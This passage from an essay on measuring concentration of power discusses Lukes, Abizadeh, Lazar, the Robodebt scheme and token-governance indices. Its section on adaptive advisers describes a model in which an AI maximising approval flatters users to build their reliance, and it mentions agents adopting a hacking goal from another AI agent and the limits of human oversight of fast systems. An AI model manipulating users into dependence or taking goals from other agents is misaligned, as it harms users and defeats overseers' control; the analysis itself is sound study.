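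The calculation is harder if no single council can solve the problem. Suppose thirty suburbs would all have to allow cheap flats, because any suburb that refused would attract the wealthiest residents and ruin the plan. Dahl's difference is zero for each council, since nothing changes if it acts alone. The Deegan-Packel index, which Abe applied to the Security Council, would treat the thirty councils as one winning coalition and assign each a thirtieth of the control, so the sum of the squared shares would be about 0.03. The index seems to give the better answer if the councils already meet and could make an agreement. Lukes similarly attributes power to a group only if its members could have combined or organised to act differently. If the councils could not have done so, the measure should record no holder for the outcome, and the homelessness figure has to show what the measure leaves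 out.

### Having power without acting or causing anything

Abizadeh (2025) takes a middle position in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, a defence of structural power that appeared in December. The paper sets aside the power of structures themselves and examines the power people have because of their positions in them. The structure explains this power, but the holder is still an agent.

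Abizadeh's account centres on the capacity to obtain what one might want. To find out whether someone has power over an outcome, he applies what he calls the welcome test, asking whether the outcome would come about if that person favoured it. A single lucky result is not enough, because outcomes must vary systematically with the person's preferences.

One of Abizadeh's examples is a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes. They learn that a police officer is building a case against him and kill the officer without telling him. The godfather did nothing, but the officer died because of what the godfather would have wanted. Fear of punishment can explain such obedience, but Abizadeh also describes a bedridden godfather who can no longer punish anyone, and whose henchmen serve him because they can't imagine any other life. He calls this elicitory power, meaning power that works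 without the holder's intentional actions. Lukes would probably agree that the godfather has power, since he accepts that a person can have power without acting when other people's attitudes bring about what that person wants.

The more controversial case is a small business owner whose family duties prevent her from moving. The government keeps business taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it raised them. The immobile owner gets the taxes she wants, although neither her actions nor her preferences affected the government. Barry and Dowding would call this luck, but Abizadeh calls it power, because the tax rate tracks what owners in her position want. If businesses came to depend on educated workers, owners would prefer higher taxes that paid for schools, and the government would raise them. By contrast, someone who gets clean water from an existing system merely benefits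 from it, because the pipes would still deliver water if that person came to prefer kombucha.

Whether the owner controls the tax rate depends on how her preferences are assumed to change. The rate follows an economic change that affects every owner, but it stays the same if she alone comes to want higher taxes. She resembles Dahl's chameleon, the senator who looks influential because he always votes with the majority. Abizadeh can reply that she agrees with the other owners because of her position, not because she guesses what they want. Still, a control score should predict what would happen if its holder's aims changed, and a change in this owner's aims alone would have no effect. Abizadeh's argument is therefore much more convincing for the godfather than for the owner. Abizadeh suspects that people in her position are not appropriate targets of resentment, although others might reasonably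 ask them to help prevent harm.

Including structural power of this kind does not necessarily make power look more concentrated because, as Abizadeh points out, it can be equally shared. If a society has an effective norm that people give up their seats to anyone in physical hardship, everyone has the power to get a seat when they need one. But shared preferences make it hard to count the holders. Suppose 300 business owners want the same tax rate and together determine it. Listing them separately with equal shares counts the people who have the power, and gives an index of about 0.003 for that decision. Listing them as a single bloc counts the different sets of demands the government has to satisfy, and gives an index of 1.00.

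### A market that forces every firm to act alike

None of these writers discusses the following market, but it shows how their views differ. A hundred mills of equal size supply a valley with flour. Filtering its smoke would raise a mill's costs by 5 per cent, and buyers always choose the cheapest flour. Any mill that fits a filter loses its customers to the others and closes within a year. No mill has a filter, although every owner would prefer clean air.

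| View | Entry for the market itself | Agents with control over the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lukes | None | A government that could require filters, or the owners if they could organise |
| Hayward | A source of power, but with no formula for its share | People who could change the market's rules together |
| Burns and colleagues | Structural power | Anyone who could change the market's rules |
| Arendt | None, since competition is a force of circumstances | Citizens, if they act together |
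| Lazar | None, with a separate record of who breathes the smoke | A government that could require filters |
| Abizadeh | Set aside | The owners as joint contributors, and perhaps the buyers |

Lukes would accept that an owner can fit a filter, but the air would be just as dirty afterwards, so no owner acting alone could make a significant difference. On his account, a government that could require filters has power over the smoke even if it has never considered requiring them.

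Abizadeh's entry is different because he does not think an agent has to be decisive. He imagines three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two could have done it, so the victim would have died even if one had not pushed. Dahl's difference gives each assassin zero, but Abizadeh counts each as a partial cause, because each belongs to a pair that was sufficient and needed both its members. He also thinks people can exercise power in producing side effects they regret, if they have stronger reasons to carry on. The mill owners might therefore exercise power together over the smoke, even though none wants it. The buyers have a different kind of claim to power, because the mills would fit filters if buyers became willing to pay more for flour from clean mills. But a buyer who wants clean air and still chooses the cheapest flour does not get the clean air.

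Suppose now that one person buys all hundred mills, that no government can regulate them, and that the valley has no other source of flour. The new owner can fit filters everywhere, raise the price and keep the customers, or leave the smoke as it is. If a measure listed the market as the only holder of control over the smoke before the purchase, its index stays at 1.00 when the owner replaces the market, so it does not show the monopoly. If the measure listed only agents, its index rises from 0.01 to 1.00, provided the hundred owners could have made an agreement. If they could not have made one, the measure shows no holder before the purchase and one after it.

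## Automated systems as tools, delegates or holders

Unlike the market that kept the mills from fitting filters, automated systems usually have designers, owners and an off switch, so there is often a person who might hold whatever control the system appears to have. Lazar calls computer systems "automatic authorities" when people use them to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others can know, what they can have and what their options are. Governments use such systems to help allocate visas, housing and welfare, and companies use them to price insurance and choose what people see online.

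### A test for when a system has power

Lazar suggests, as a rough guide, that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. This guide works for people as well as machines.

A can affect B by making B's life go better or worse, by changing B's options, or by changing what B believes and wants. Lazar judges A's power by how large and robust these effects are and how much of B's life they cover, counting exposure to risk as well as actual harm. A researcher could look for such effects by comparing people who are subject to a system with similar people who are not. Small effects on individuals can add up. Suppose ten million voters are evenly split between two parties, and a news feed leads one in a hundred of one party's supporters to switch to the other. The feed has little power over any single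 voter, but it creates a margin of 100,000 votes.

An epidemic can affect people at least as much as any software, and often no one controls it. The only reason it does not count as a holder of control is that it could not have done otherwise.

The ability to do otherwise is the hardest part to establish for software. Lazar contrasts a system that applies pre-programmed rules, which may be only a tool, with one whose programming comes from its own learning. Varied output is poor evidence of this ability, since a payroll program pays people different amounts by following one fixed rule, and a tossed coin varies at random. Better evidence would be that the system finds another route when someone blocks its usual one, or changes its behaviour when its actions begin to have different effects. Lazar does not require the system to be conscious, sentient or a moral agent.

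Effective control is the practical ability to direct, correct or stop a system, not just the authority to do so. It requires being able to find out what the system is doing, recognise a mistake and intervene in time. The best evidence of control is a record of someone doing this successfully. Lazar thinks control may fail when a system learns its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale that its designers and operators cannot manage. If an automated trading system can lose a pension fund's money in two minutes and its supervisor checks the alerts once an hour, the off switch lets the supervisor prevent later losses but not the first.

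A system that cannot do otherwise is a tool, however large its effects. A system that can do otherwise but remains under someone's effective control is more like a delegate, such as an employee who chooses how to do a job but whose manager can overrule them. A system that meets all three of Lazar's conditions is a holder of control.

The same chatbot can be a delegate for one outcome and close to a holder for another, so it makes more sense to apply the test to each outcome than to the product as a whole. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, though that seems too quick a judgment about some of what they do. He also observes that when a chatbot refuses a request because of its maker's terms of service, the company is using the model to govern users. The company wrote the policy and can change it, so control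 over these refusals belongs largely to the company. But nobody at the company chose what the chatbot tells a particular user about their divorce, and probably nobody will read it before the user does. The company can retrain the model if such replies turn out badly, but too late to help this user.

### Robodebt

The test has a clear result for Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to reclaim welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its overview, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the debts arose.

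Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office totals for longer periods, often a whole financial year. The software compared these totals with what people had declared and required them to explain any discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

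Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (these figures are invented), the software calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for $5,850, and perhaps a 10 per cent penalty, although she owes nothing.

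Before the scheme, officials at the Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. Many people had moved since they last claimed, and the department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to use the website. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

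The Robodebt software substantially affected people, but it could not have acted differently. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the system was extremely rigid and would stay in place until people changed its rules.

Officials also had effective control over the system. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, notes that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its problems and later restarted it. When a tribunal set aside debts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned, the department reworked those cases using other evidence and kept using averaging for everyone else. In November 2019 a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averages alone.

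Whoever sets a rule that software applies automatically decides every case that falls under it, including the cases of people they have never heard of. No official individually decided that the woman in the example owed $5,850, and the software had no aims that anyone could have appealed to. But if officials had wanted a different result, they could have changed the rule for her and for everyone in her position.

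Automation also moved control upwards. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked the file, contacted the recipient and asked employers for details, so each officer could prevent a false debt. Under Robodebt they had far fewer chances to do so. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. A measure that listed the software as a holder would credit it with the control the officers lost, when it had actually gone to the people who set the rule.

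Several people and bodies had a chance to stop the scheme or did something that could have led others to stop it.

| Person or body | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, 2014 | Advise on the law | They warned that averaging might not be consistent with it |
| Minister for Social Services, February 2015 | Approve or refuse further work | Scott Morrison approved it, including work on any changes needed to the law |
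| Cabinet's budget committee, March 2015 | Approve or refuse the scheme | It approved a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | Report on whether the scheme was lawful | The Ombudsman reported that its rules reflected the law |
| Tribunal members | Set aside individual debts | Some did, but the department ignored their reasoning in other cases |
| Minister for Government Services, November 2019 | End the practice | The minister ended it after the government's top legal adviser found averaging alone could not prove a debt |

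Formal authority is a poor guide to control here. The Cabinet committee could have refused the scheme, but the proposal it received left out the most important fact. The power to make a decision gives people little control over consequences they don't know about, as with the engineers who built the Egyptian dams. Anyone who kept the facts from the committee may have had more control over the result than most of the ministers who approved the scheme.

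The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services about the use of averaging while they were preparing the proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission judged that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence by either, and did not refer them for prosecution. It found that the other four people, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

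The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he understood the proposal involved averaging and had received a warning that this was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he had relied on his departments, as ministers had to, and had no reason to realise that the proposal was misleading. The disagreement affects how one would divide control between the minister and his officials, but it gives no reason to assign any to the software.

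### An adviser whose influence grows

Robodebt's rules stayed the same until officials changed them. Systems that adapt to their users are harder to classify because the control they affect can grow without anyone changing a rule.

Oberman gives the example of someone who starts asking an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later the person cannot work out the route alone. In the model, εₜ is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round t, and it changes according to the equation

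εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Here mₜ is the adviser's message, η(mₜ) is how strongly that message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − εₜ slows the growth as less independent behaviour remains. For example, if ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the next value of ε is 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can send the most helpful message, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery. In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade during a session, and a message that builds it lowers approval by 0.1 in that round. But people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate it more highly. If the user starts with no reliance, one reliance-building message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round of delay reduces the value of future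 approval by 5 per cent.

Building reliance is worthwhile for the adviser only if enough rounds remain before a reset returns reliance to zero. In a session of 15 rounds, a message that builds reliance in the first round raises the adviser's reward over the 14 later rounds by a total of 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097. This is less than the 0.1 of reward the adviser gives up by sending it, so the best policy is to give helpful answers throughout. With 16 rounds and the same reward function, the gain is about 0.102, and the best policy is to begin by building reliance.

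In a 16-round session, only the first reliance-building message is worth sending, so reliance reaches just 1 per cent. If the relationship never resets, Oberman's formulas imply, with the same figures, that the adviser should build reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47 per cent of the person's behaviour follows the advice. Because the advice in this example can always direct the person away from the task they value, the person is then guaranteed only 53 per cent of what they could have achieved alone. The more weight the adviser gives to the future, the closer the best policy comes to complete reliance.

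These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of what real chatbots do. Oberman calls the equation a caricature. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third road. But Oberman cites a 2026 analysis by Sharma and colleagues that found measurable deference to AI systems in real conversations.

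The person in this model loses control, but the adviser does not necessarily gain it. A company that runs such an adviser chooses to reward it for approval and may also choose how long its sessions last. In the example, resetting the adviser after 15 rounds would remove the incentive to build reliance. The company could also impose a fixed cap on reliance, which would limit how much of their guarantee people could lose. Neither measure would undo what the advice had already caused. If the company can take these measures and could find out that they are needed, it has effective control over how dependent its users become, even if it never intervenes, and the adviser is its delegate.

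The company would have this control only if someone monitored reliance over time and could limit it. A check at launch would not be enough because, as Oberman shows, every message can pass a test of its immediate effect while reliance keeps growing.

Controlling how many people follow the advice is also different from controlling where it leads them. Suppose 47 per cent of a town's drivers follow an assistant's directions. The company controls that traffic if it can send drivers past a particular shop by changing a setting. But if the routes come from a model that nobody can adjust precisely, the company controls only how many drivers follow the directions. The model might hold control over where they go if it chose routes in light of a goal of its own, but otherwise that control has no holder.

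Counting the adviser as one holder or many can also change the result, because a popular system runs as millions of separate conversations. Suppose ten million people begin with equal shares of control and each hands 5 per cent of their share to the same company's assistant. If each person's conversation counts as a separate holder, the sum of the squared shares falls by almost a tenth, which would indicate that power had become more dispersed. If the company counts as the holder of everything people handed over, the sum rises about 25,000-fold. The company is the right holder to list if it can steer all the conversations at once.

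### Control through design and configuration

AI agents can send messages, edit files and spend money as well as advise. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that power relations remain in organisations that use agents, and that agents give the most leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. Shariff draws on Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the probability that others will obey it.

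One policy that Shariff discusses allows a treasurer to pay invoices but requires a department head's consent for any above $500. Suppose an AI agent takes over the payments, and the engineer who configures it sets the threshold at $5,000. Under the rulebook, a $3,000 invoice still needs the department head's consent, but the agent pays it without asking. The engineer and anyone else who can edit the setting now have control that the department head used to have. A researcher who measured power from the organisation chart would miss this. Shariff proposes comparing records of actual decisions with the documented rules to find such gaps, but has not yet tested the method.

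Several people or companies usually share control over an agent's configuration, so calling any one of them "the person behind the agent" would hide how control is divided. One company trains the model, another sets the agent's permissions, and an employee gives it tasks. If the employee can choose which supplier the agent contacts but cannot raise its spending limit, the employee controls the choice of supplier and somebody else controls the limit.

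The argument from configuration is convincing as long as agents stay within their instructions and someone keeps track of them, but neither is guaranteed. In the Hugging Face incident, the people who deployed the agents presumably did not intend them to adopt a hacking goal from another AI agent. Shariff also cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that companies are deploying agents faster than they are developing ways to govern them.

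Whoever sets the permissions of agents like these determines which systems they can reach, and so has some control over how much damage they can do. But that person has control over which target the agents choose only if he or she can notice and intervene in time. Agents that pursue a goal no person gave them, find new routes when someone blocks them and work too fast for anyone to respond would meet all of Lazar's conditions. They would stop being holders as soon as someone regained the ability to stop them, perhaps within hours. An index calculated once a year could easily miss such an episode, however much harm it did.

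Past incidents also give people more control over future ones. An operator who can learn from them that agents pick up harmful goals from one another, and who could restrict the agents' access, has some control over what happens next.

### People who cannot correct the system

Tracing control back to people can credit them with more control than they have. A minister may be formally in charge of software they do not understand and have no time to examine. The National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in a single portfolio's budget submission, and that the committee considering it met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. The Commission concluded that ministers had neither the time nor, in most cases, the ability to re-examine what their departments had certified. A measure that gave Morrison all the control over Robodebt because he was the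 minister would greatly overstate what he could do.

People whose job is to correct mistakes can also have formal authority over a case but little control over its outcome. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes newer Australian systems in which people can ask a tribunal to review a decision, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then makes the decision again.

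The objection is stronger for systems that learn. A competent lawyer could have read Robodebt's averaging rule and seen what was wrong with it, while an official who discovers that a trained model is refusing valid claims may not know what to change. The official could withdraw the model, but that option gives little control if a million people would then go without benefits because the staff who used to process claims have gone.

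However, listing the system as the holder gives people an excuse. Ministers and departments defended Robodebt for years by citing the Ombudsman's favourable report, to which Human Services staff had contributed a good deal. Their defence would have been even easier if everyone had accepted that the software was in charge. Some of the ignorance about the law was also avoidable. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department neither had it finalised nor acted on it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision would very likely have prevented the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. If ignorance kept officials off the list of holders, they would have a good reason not to seek legal advice or read it.

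It is therefore reasonable to follow Lukes and consider both what people knew and what they could have found out with modest effort. This keeps senior officials who ignored legal warnings on the list of holders. The list need not include a minister whose staff hid the problem well, or a tribunal member who could only send a case back to the same software.

The worry about excuses is mainly about responsibility, and people can be responsible for giving up control. Suppose an official installs a benefits system knowing that nobody will be able to correct it. The official has control on the day of that decision but may have none a year later. In that case, a measure for the later year should not list the official as a holder, though an inquiry could still blame the official for every foreseeable wrongful refusal. The software does not become a holder in the official's place. If it applies a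 fixed rule that nobody can change any longer, the outcomes have no holder, because the software could not do otherwise.

When it is disputed whether an official controls an automated system, one could ask the official to correct a known type of error and check whether the next thousand decisions change. Outsiders could do this more easily under the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It proposed that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. According to The New Daily, the government had not created a legal framework or an auditing body by April 2026.

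## Four ways to account for outcomes that no agent controls

No agent controls the decisions of a benefits system that nobody can correct any longer, or many of the deaths in an epidemic. Anyone who calculates a concentration index has to decide how to treat such outcomes. There are four obvious ways, and they can give very different scores for the same country.

The index in the earlier examples is the sum of the squared control shares. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and mostly use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. It equals 1 if one holder has all the control and 1/n if n holders have equal shares, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score. Squaring makes large holders count for much more than small ones. A holder with 60 per cent adds 0.36 to the index, while six holders with 10 per cent each add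 a total of 0.06.

### One country and four scores

Suppose four groups each have 25 per cent of the control over what happens in a country. The index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. A process, such as a long epidemic, then begins to settle 60 per cent of the outcomes, and each group keeps 10 per cent. (These figures are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.)

| Treatment of the 60 per cent | Calculation | Index | Equal holders with the same score |
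|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out and rescale the groups' shares to total one | 4 × 0.25² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Count the process as a holder | 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Report it as unheld, without rescaling | 4 × 0.1² | 0.04 | 25 |
| Assign it to one group that runs the process | 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² | 0.52 | 1.9 |

Rescaling shows, correctly, that no group has gained control relative to the others, but it hides that each has lost more than half of its control.

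Counting the process as a holder can lower the score or raise it. If the epidemic settled only 20 per cent of outcomes and each of the four groups kept 20 per cent, there would be five equal holders and the index would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. It would return to 0.25 once the epidemic settled 40 per cent, and rise after that. As the epidemic worsened, power would therefore appear to disperse and then to concentrate, although the groups would be losing control the whole time.

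Without rescaling, the score of 0.04 is the same as that of a country with 25 equally powerful groups. If one group seizes all the control the other three have left, it holds 40 per cent and has no human rival. Yet the index is only 0.16, lower than the 0.25 for four equal groups that hold all the control between them. Readers can make sense of the score only if they also know that 60 per cent of outcomes are unheld.

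Assigning the process to one group gives the highest score, 0.52. This is reasonable if the group has effective control of the process, but not if it is only the legal owner. If the group can direct only half of what the system settles, it has 40 per cent of the control, the other three groups have 10 per cent each, and 30 per cent is unheld. The score of 0.52 also doesn't show that six sevenths of the group's control depends on one system, which a court might be able to switch off.

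### Two defects of counting the process

Suppose there is no epidemic, but a dictator takes 60 per cent of the control and leaves each of the four groups with 10 per cent. The index is again 0.40. Unlike an epidemic, a dictator can use this year's power to take more next year and can punish anyone who objects. Someone who knows only the index cannot tell whether the country needs more hospitals or a new constitution. If the epidemic ended in the same month as the dictator's coup, the index would not change.

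The score also depends on how one describes the process. Health officials might record the epidemic as six provincial outbreaks, each of which settles 10 per cent of outcomes. There are then ten equal holders and the index is 0.10, although nobody is healthier or more powerful than before. With k equal outbreaks, the index is

0.36/k + 0.04.

The score is 0.22 with two outbreaks and 0.16 with three. As k grows, it approaches 0.04, the score for treating the whole epidemic as unheld. Listing every infection as a tiny holder of control therefore gives almost the same result as listing none.

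One process could be defined as whatever a single intervention would stop. This is a sensible way for a health ministry to organise its work, but it would make the index depend, oddly, on which interventions have been discovered. Six diseases that needed six vaccines would count as six processes. If a laboratory discovered one vaccine against all six, they would count as one process, and the score would jump from 0.10 to 0.40 before anyone was vaccinated.

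### Whether people are easier to count

Groups of people seem to raise the same problem, because one could always list the members of a party, a family or a company separately. If each of the four groups has 100 members with an equal say, listing the members instead of the groups lowers the original index from 0.25 to 0.0025.

Whether a group of people is one holder of control or several is usually a question of fact. A researcher can ask whether one decision can move all the members' shares together, for instance because a leader can expel anyone who disobeys. The best evidence comes from votes on which the leader and the members want different things. If the members follow the leader anyway, the leader has their control. If they vote together only because they agree, they are separate holders, and the bloc may break up when their interests change. The answer for a loose alliance will often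 be unclear, but it affects what happens next, whereas next year's harvest will be the same whether officials call the epidemic one outbreak or six.

Facts about people can still be hard to get. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) measured how concentrated the ownership of Chainlink is. Chainlink is a digital token whose owners appear on a public record only as addresses (strings of characters), and one owner can have many addresses. When the researchers merged the addresses that public labels linked to the same operator, the concentration index rose from 0.0135 to 0.0562. Almost all of the increase came from seven equal wallets that hold the issuer's reserve. The researchers did not merge automated trading programs that shared only a generic label, because such a label doesn't show that the same firm runs them. For two tokens they studied, the labels covered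 only about a third of the value that moved in an average week, so some addresses that still look separate probably have the same owner.

Seven wallets are one holder if the same people can move the tokens in all of them. Whether they can is a matter of fact, even if researchers can't discover it, but no similar fact determines how many holders an epidemic is.

### Shares that decide nothing

Company law seems to support leaving non-agents out and rescaling. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that a company can hold its own shares, for example after buying them back from investors. These treasury shares carry no votes and earn no dividends. The same is true of unvested shares, which employees receive on conditions they have not yet met. Only the remaining shares, called outstanding shares,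 count at a shareholders' meeting.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and four owners with 25 each. The company buys 15 shares from each owner, so that it holds 60 and each owner keeps 10. Each owner now has 10 of the 40 votes, and the index of voting power is still 0.25.

The numbers are the same as in the epidemic example, but here rescaling loses nothing. The company's 60 shares carry no votes, so the four owners still settle every question at the meeting. The epidemic, by contrast, settles 60 per cent of outcomes, and the groups share control only over the rest. Treasury shares therefore don't justify rescaling when a non-agent settles some of the outcomes. It is safe to drop a non-agent without comment only if it settles none of the outcomes that the index covers.

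A better corporate parallel for the epidemic is a firm with no controlling owner. Researchers often class a firm as widely held if no shareholder has more than a certain fraction of the votes, commonly 20 per cent. They record that it has no controlling owner and do not list the stock market as one, which resembles reporting an unheld share. But such a firm may have a chief executive who does as he or she likes, so before calling an outcome unheld, a researcher should check whether an agent missing from the list controls it.

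### Following ownership to the end of the chain

Research on ownership also does something equivalent to assigning a process to whoever runs it. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for measuring power in networks such as those formed by companies that own one another. It distinguishes ultimate controllers, at the end of a chain of ownership, from intermediaries, who pass control along it.

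For example, a family might own 51 per cent of a holding company that owns 51 per cent of a mill. The family is entitled to only about 26 per cent of the mill's profits, but it can win every vote in both companies. A study that traces ownership back to the family better identifies who could close the mill than one that stops at the holding company, the mill's largest direct shareholder.

Abeltino and colleagues note that shareholders can also have influence out of proportion to their shares without holding a majority anywhere in the chain. If the family owned 30 per cent at each stage, its control would depend on how many other shareholders voted and whether they voted together. Intermediaries can have power too. A manager of the holding company who decides which proposals the family hears about may have a good deal of control over the mill.

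The method works because each link consists of votes or orders that somebody can give. An automated system that a company can reprogram fits this pattern. An epidemic that nobody can influence has no such chain, and assigning its effects to the health minister would count the minister as a powerful holder solely because of a job title.

### Voters who never matter

Voting indices keep powerless members on the list with a score of zero, which differs from how company law treats treasury shares. Luxembourg was one such member in the early European Economic Community. Under the Council's weighted voting rules, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Community's executive needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, the only total at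 which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

Leaving Luxembourg on the list does not affect the measurement, since the square of zero is zero. Abe found the same for a player who belongs to no minimal winning coalition. An epidemic on the list would also get a zero under a formula based on how often changing one's vote would change the result, because it has no vote to change. But Luxembourg's zero means that it settled nothing, whereas the epidemic would have determined 60 per cent of outcomes, which somebody would still have to record separately.

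### Software that holds votes

The closest real case to a non-agent with a share of control comes from organisations that people run by voting with digital tokens, usually with one vote per token. Many of these organisations manage financial services that operate through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, the public record of who owns each token. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) notes that token holders may be individuals, companies, associations or smart contracts. Some tokens also sit at "burn" addresses, from which nobody can retrieve them. Eisermann and colleagues removed the burn addresses they knew of, and the tokens there, before measuring anything.

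Liu and colleagues show how much such choices matter for the token of Uniswap, a service for exchanging digital assets. They calculated the index for all 386,029 addresses with a positive balance, then for smaller sets.

| Addresses included | Index |
|---|---|
| All holders | 0.0872 |
| All except the burn address | 0.0949 |
| All except the burn address and the issuer's contracts | 0.0109 |
| Only those that sent or received the token in a 90-day period | 0.2336 |

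The highest score is about 21 times the lowest. Under the guidelines that American competition authorities adopted in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18 and unconcentrated if it is below 0.10. The choice of addresses can therefore move the token from one category to the other.

Removing the burn address raises the index, even though the address is a large holder. It has 10.76 per cent of the tokens, which adds about 0.0116 to the index. Removing it subtracts that amount, but rescaling then makes each remaining share 12 per cent larger and its square 26 per cent larger. Without rescaling, the index would be 0.0756, with nearly 11 per cent of the tokens unheld. The rescaled figure is the right one for voting power because burnt tokens, like treasury shares, cannot affect a vote.

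The issuer's contracts hold another 28 per cent. One of them, the Timelock, has enough tokens to meet the quorum for a Uniswap vote by itself, but it cannot vote. Liu and colleagues excluded addresses that cannot vote and found that it takes at least two holders to reach the quorum. Counting the Timelock would have reduced that number to one. Even two probably overstates how widely power is spread, because tokens count only after their owners assign the voting rights to themselves or someone else, and many owners never do.

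Liu and colleagues consider every version of the index defensible and recommend reporting a range, but some versions are less defensible than they suggest. A range from 0.01 to 0.23 mostly mixes answers to different questions. The burn address is irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know who can win a vote. Limiting the list to addresses that recently moved tokens doesn't help that researcher either, since owners can vote without trading. Of the 52 addresses that could vote and had enough tokens to open a proposal, 37 neither sent nor received any during the 90 days.

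Another approach is to count only the votes cast, which excludes burnt tokens and contracts that cannot vote. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) did this for 48 Uniswap votes between 2020 and 2022 and found that concentration gradually declined but remained high. The drawback is that this approach also excludes owners who could have blocked a proposal but chose not to vote.

### Holders whose votes are hard to place

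Removing tokens that can't vote is harder than removing treasury shares, because all the tokens look alike. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 token-governed organisations. To find treasury tokens, they searched each organisation's 50 largest holders for addresses that were labelled as treasury or controlled by its voting contract. In 28 of the organisations, the treasury held at least a tenth of the tokens. One organisation had let treasury tokens register to vote, and five had let unvested tokens do so. A researcher therefore has to check whether the software lets a token vote before treating it like a treasury share.

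Not all of the remaining tokens are used to vote either. When Pahari and colleagues collected their data in September 2025, 37 per cent of Uniswap's billion tokens were in the treasury, 63 per cent were outstanding and only 19 per cent were registered to vote. An owner who held 5 per cent of all the tokens and registered them all would have about 8 per cent of the outstanding tokens and 26 per cent of the registered ones. The last figure best describes the owner's power in a vote held tomorrow, but it would fall quickly if a controversial proposal led other owners to register.

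Exchanges, where people buy and store tokens, are a harder case. They held over 10 per cent of outstanding tokens on average in the organisations that Pahari and colleagues studied, mostly on behalf of customers. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote on Uniswap proposals, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. The critics evidently thought the votes belonged to Binance's customers. Yet in the bankruptcies of the crypto companies Celsius and FTX, customers ranked as unsecured creditors, as if they had lent their tokens to the companies. An exchange that can vote as it pleases is one large holder. If it has to follow its customers' instructions, the customers are the holders, and if nobody can vote with the tokens, they give nobody control.

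Sometimes owners give up their votes willingly. Curve, a trading service, gives the most voting power and income to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many people instead hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them up, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. Convex had 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve. People who own Convex's own token vote on how it is run, so finding out who controls Curve also requires finding out who controls Convex.

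An unidentified holder is different from an unheld outcome. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues found that the 100 largest holders had over 80 per cent of the tokens in each of four services, Uniswap and three similar ones. They could not identify about a third of the top voters. For tokens linked to the services themselves, they could not separate the treasury's holdings from those of founders and developers. A founder can vote and a treasury usually can't, so knowing how these holdings are divided could change the index a good deal. The unidentified voters are almost certainly people or organisations, so a measure should count their votes as "unknown". Adding those votes to the unheld share would imply that nobody had cast them.

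### Whom the AI Power Disparity Index lists

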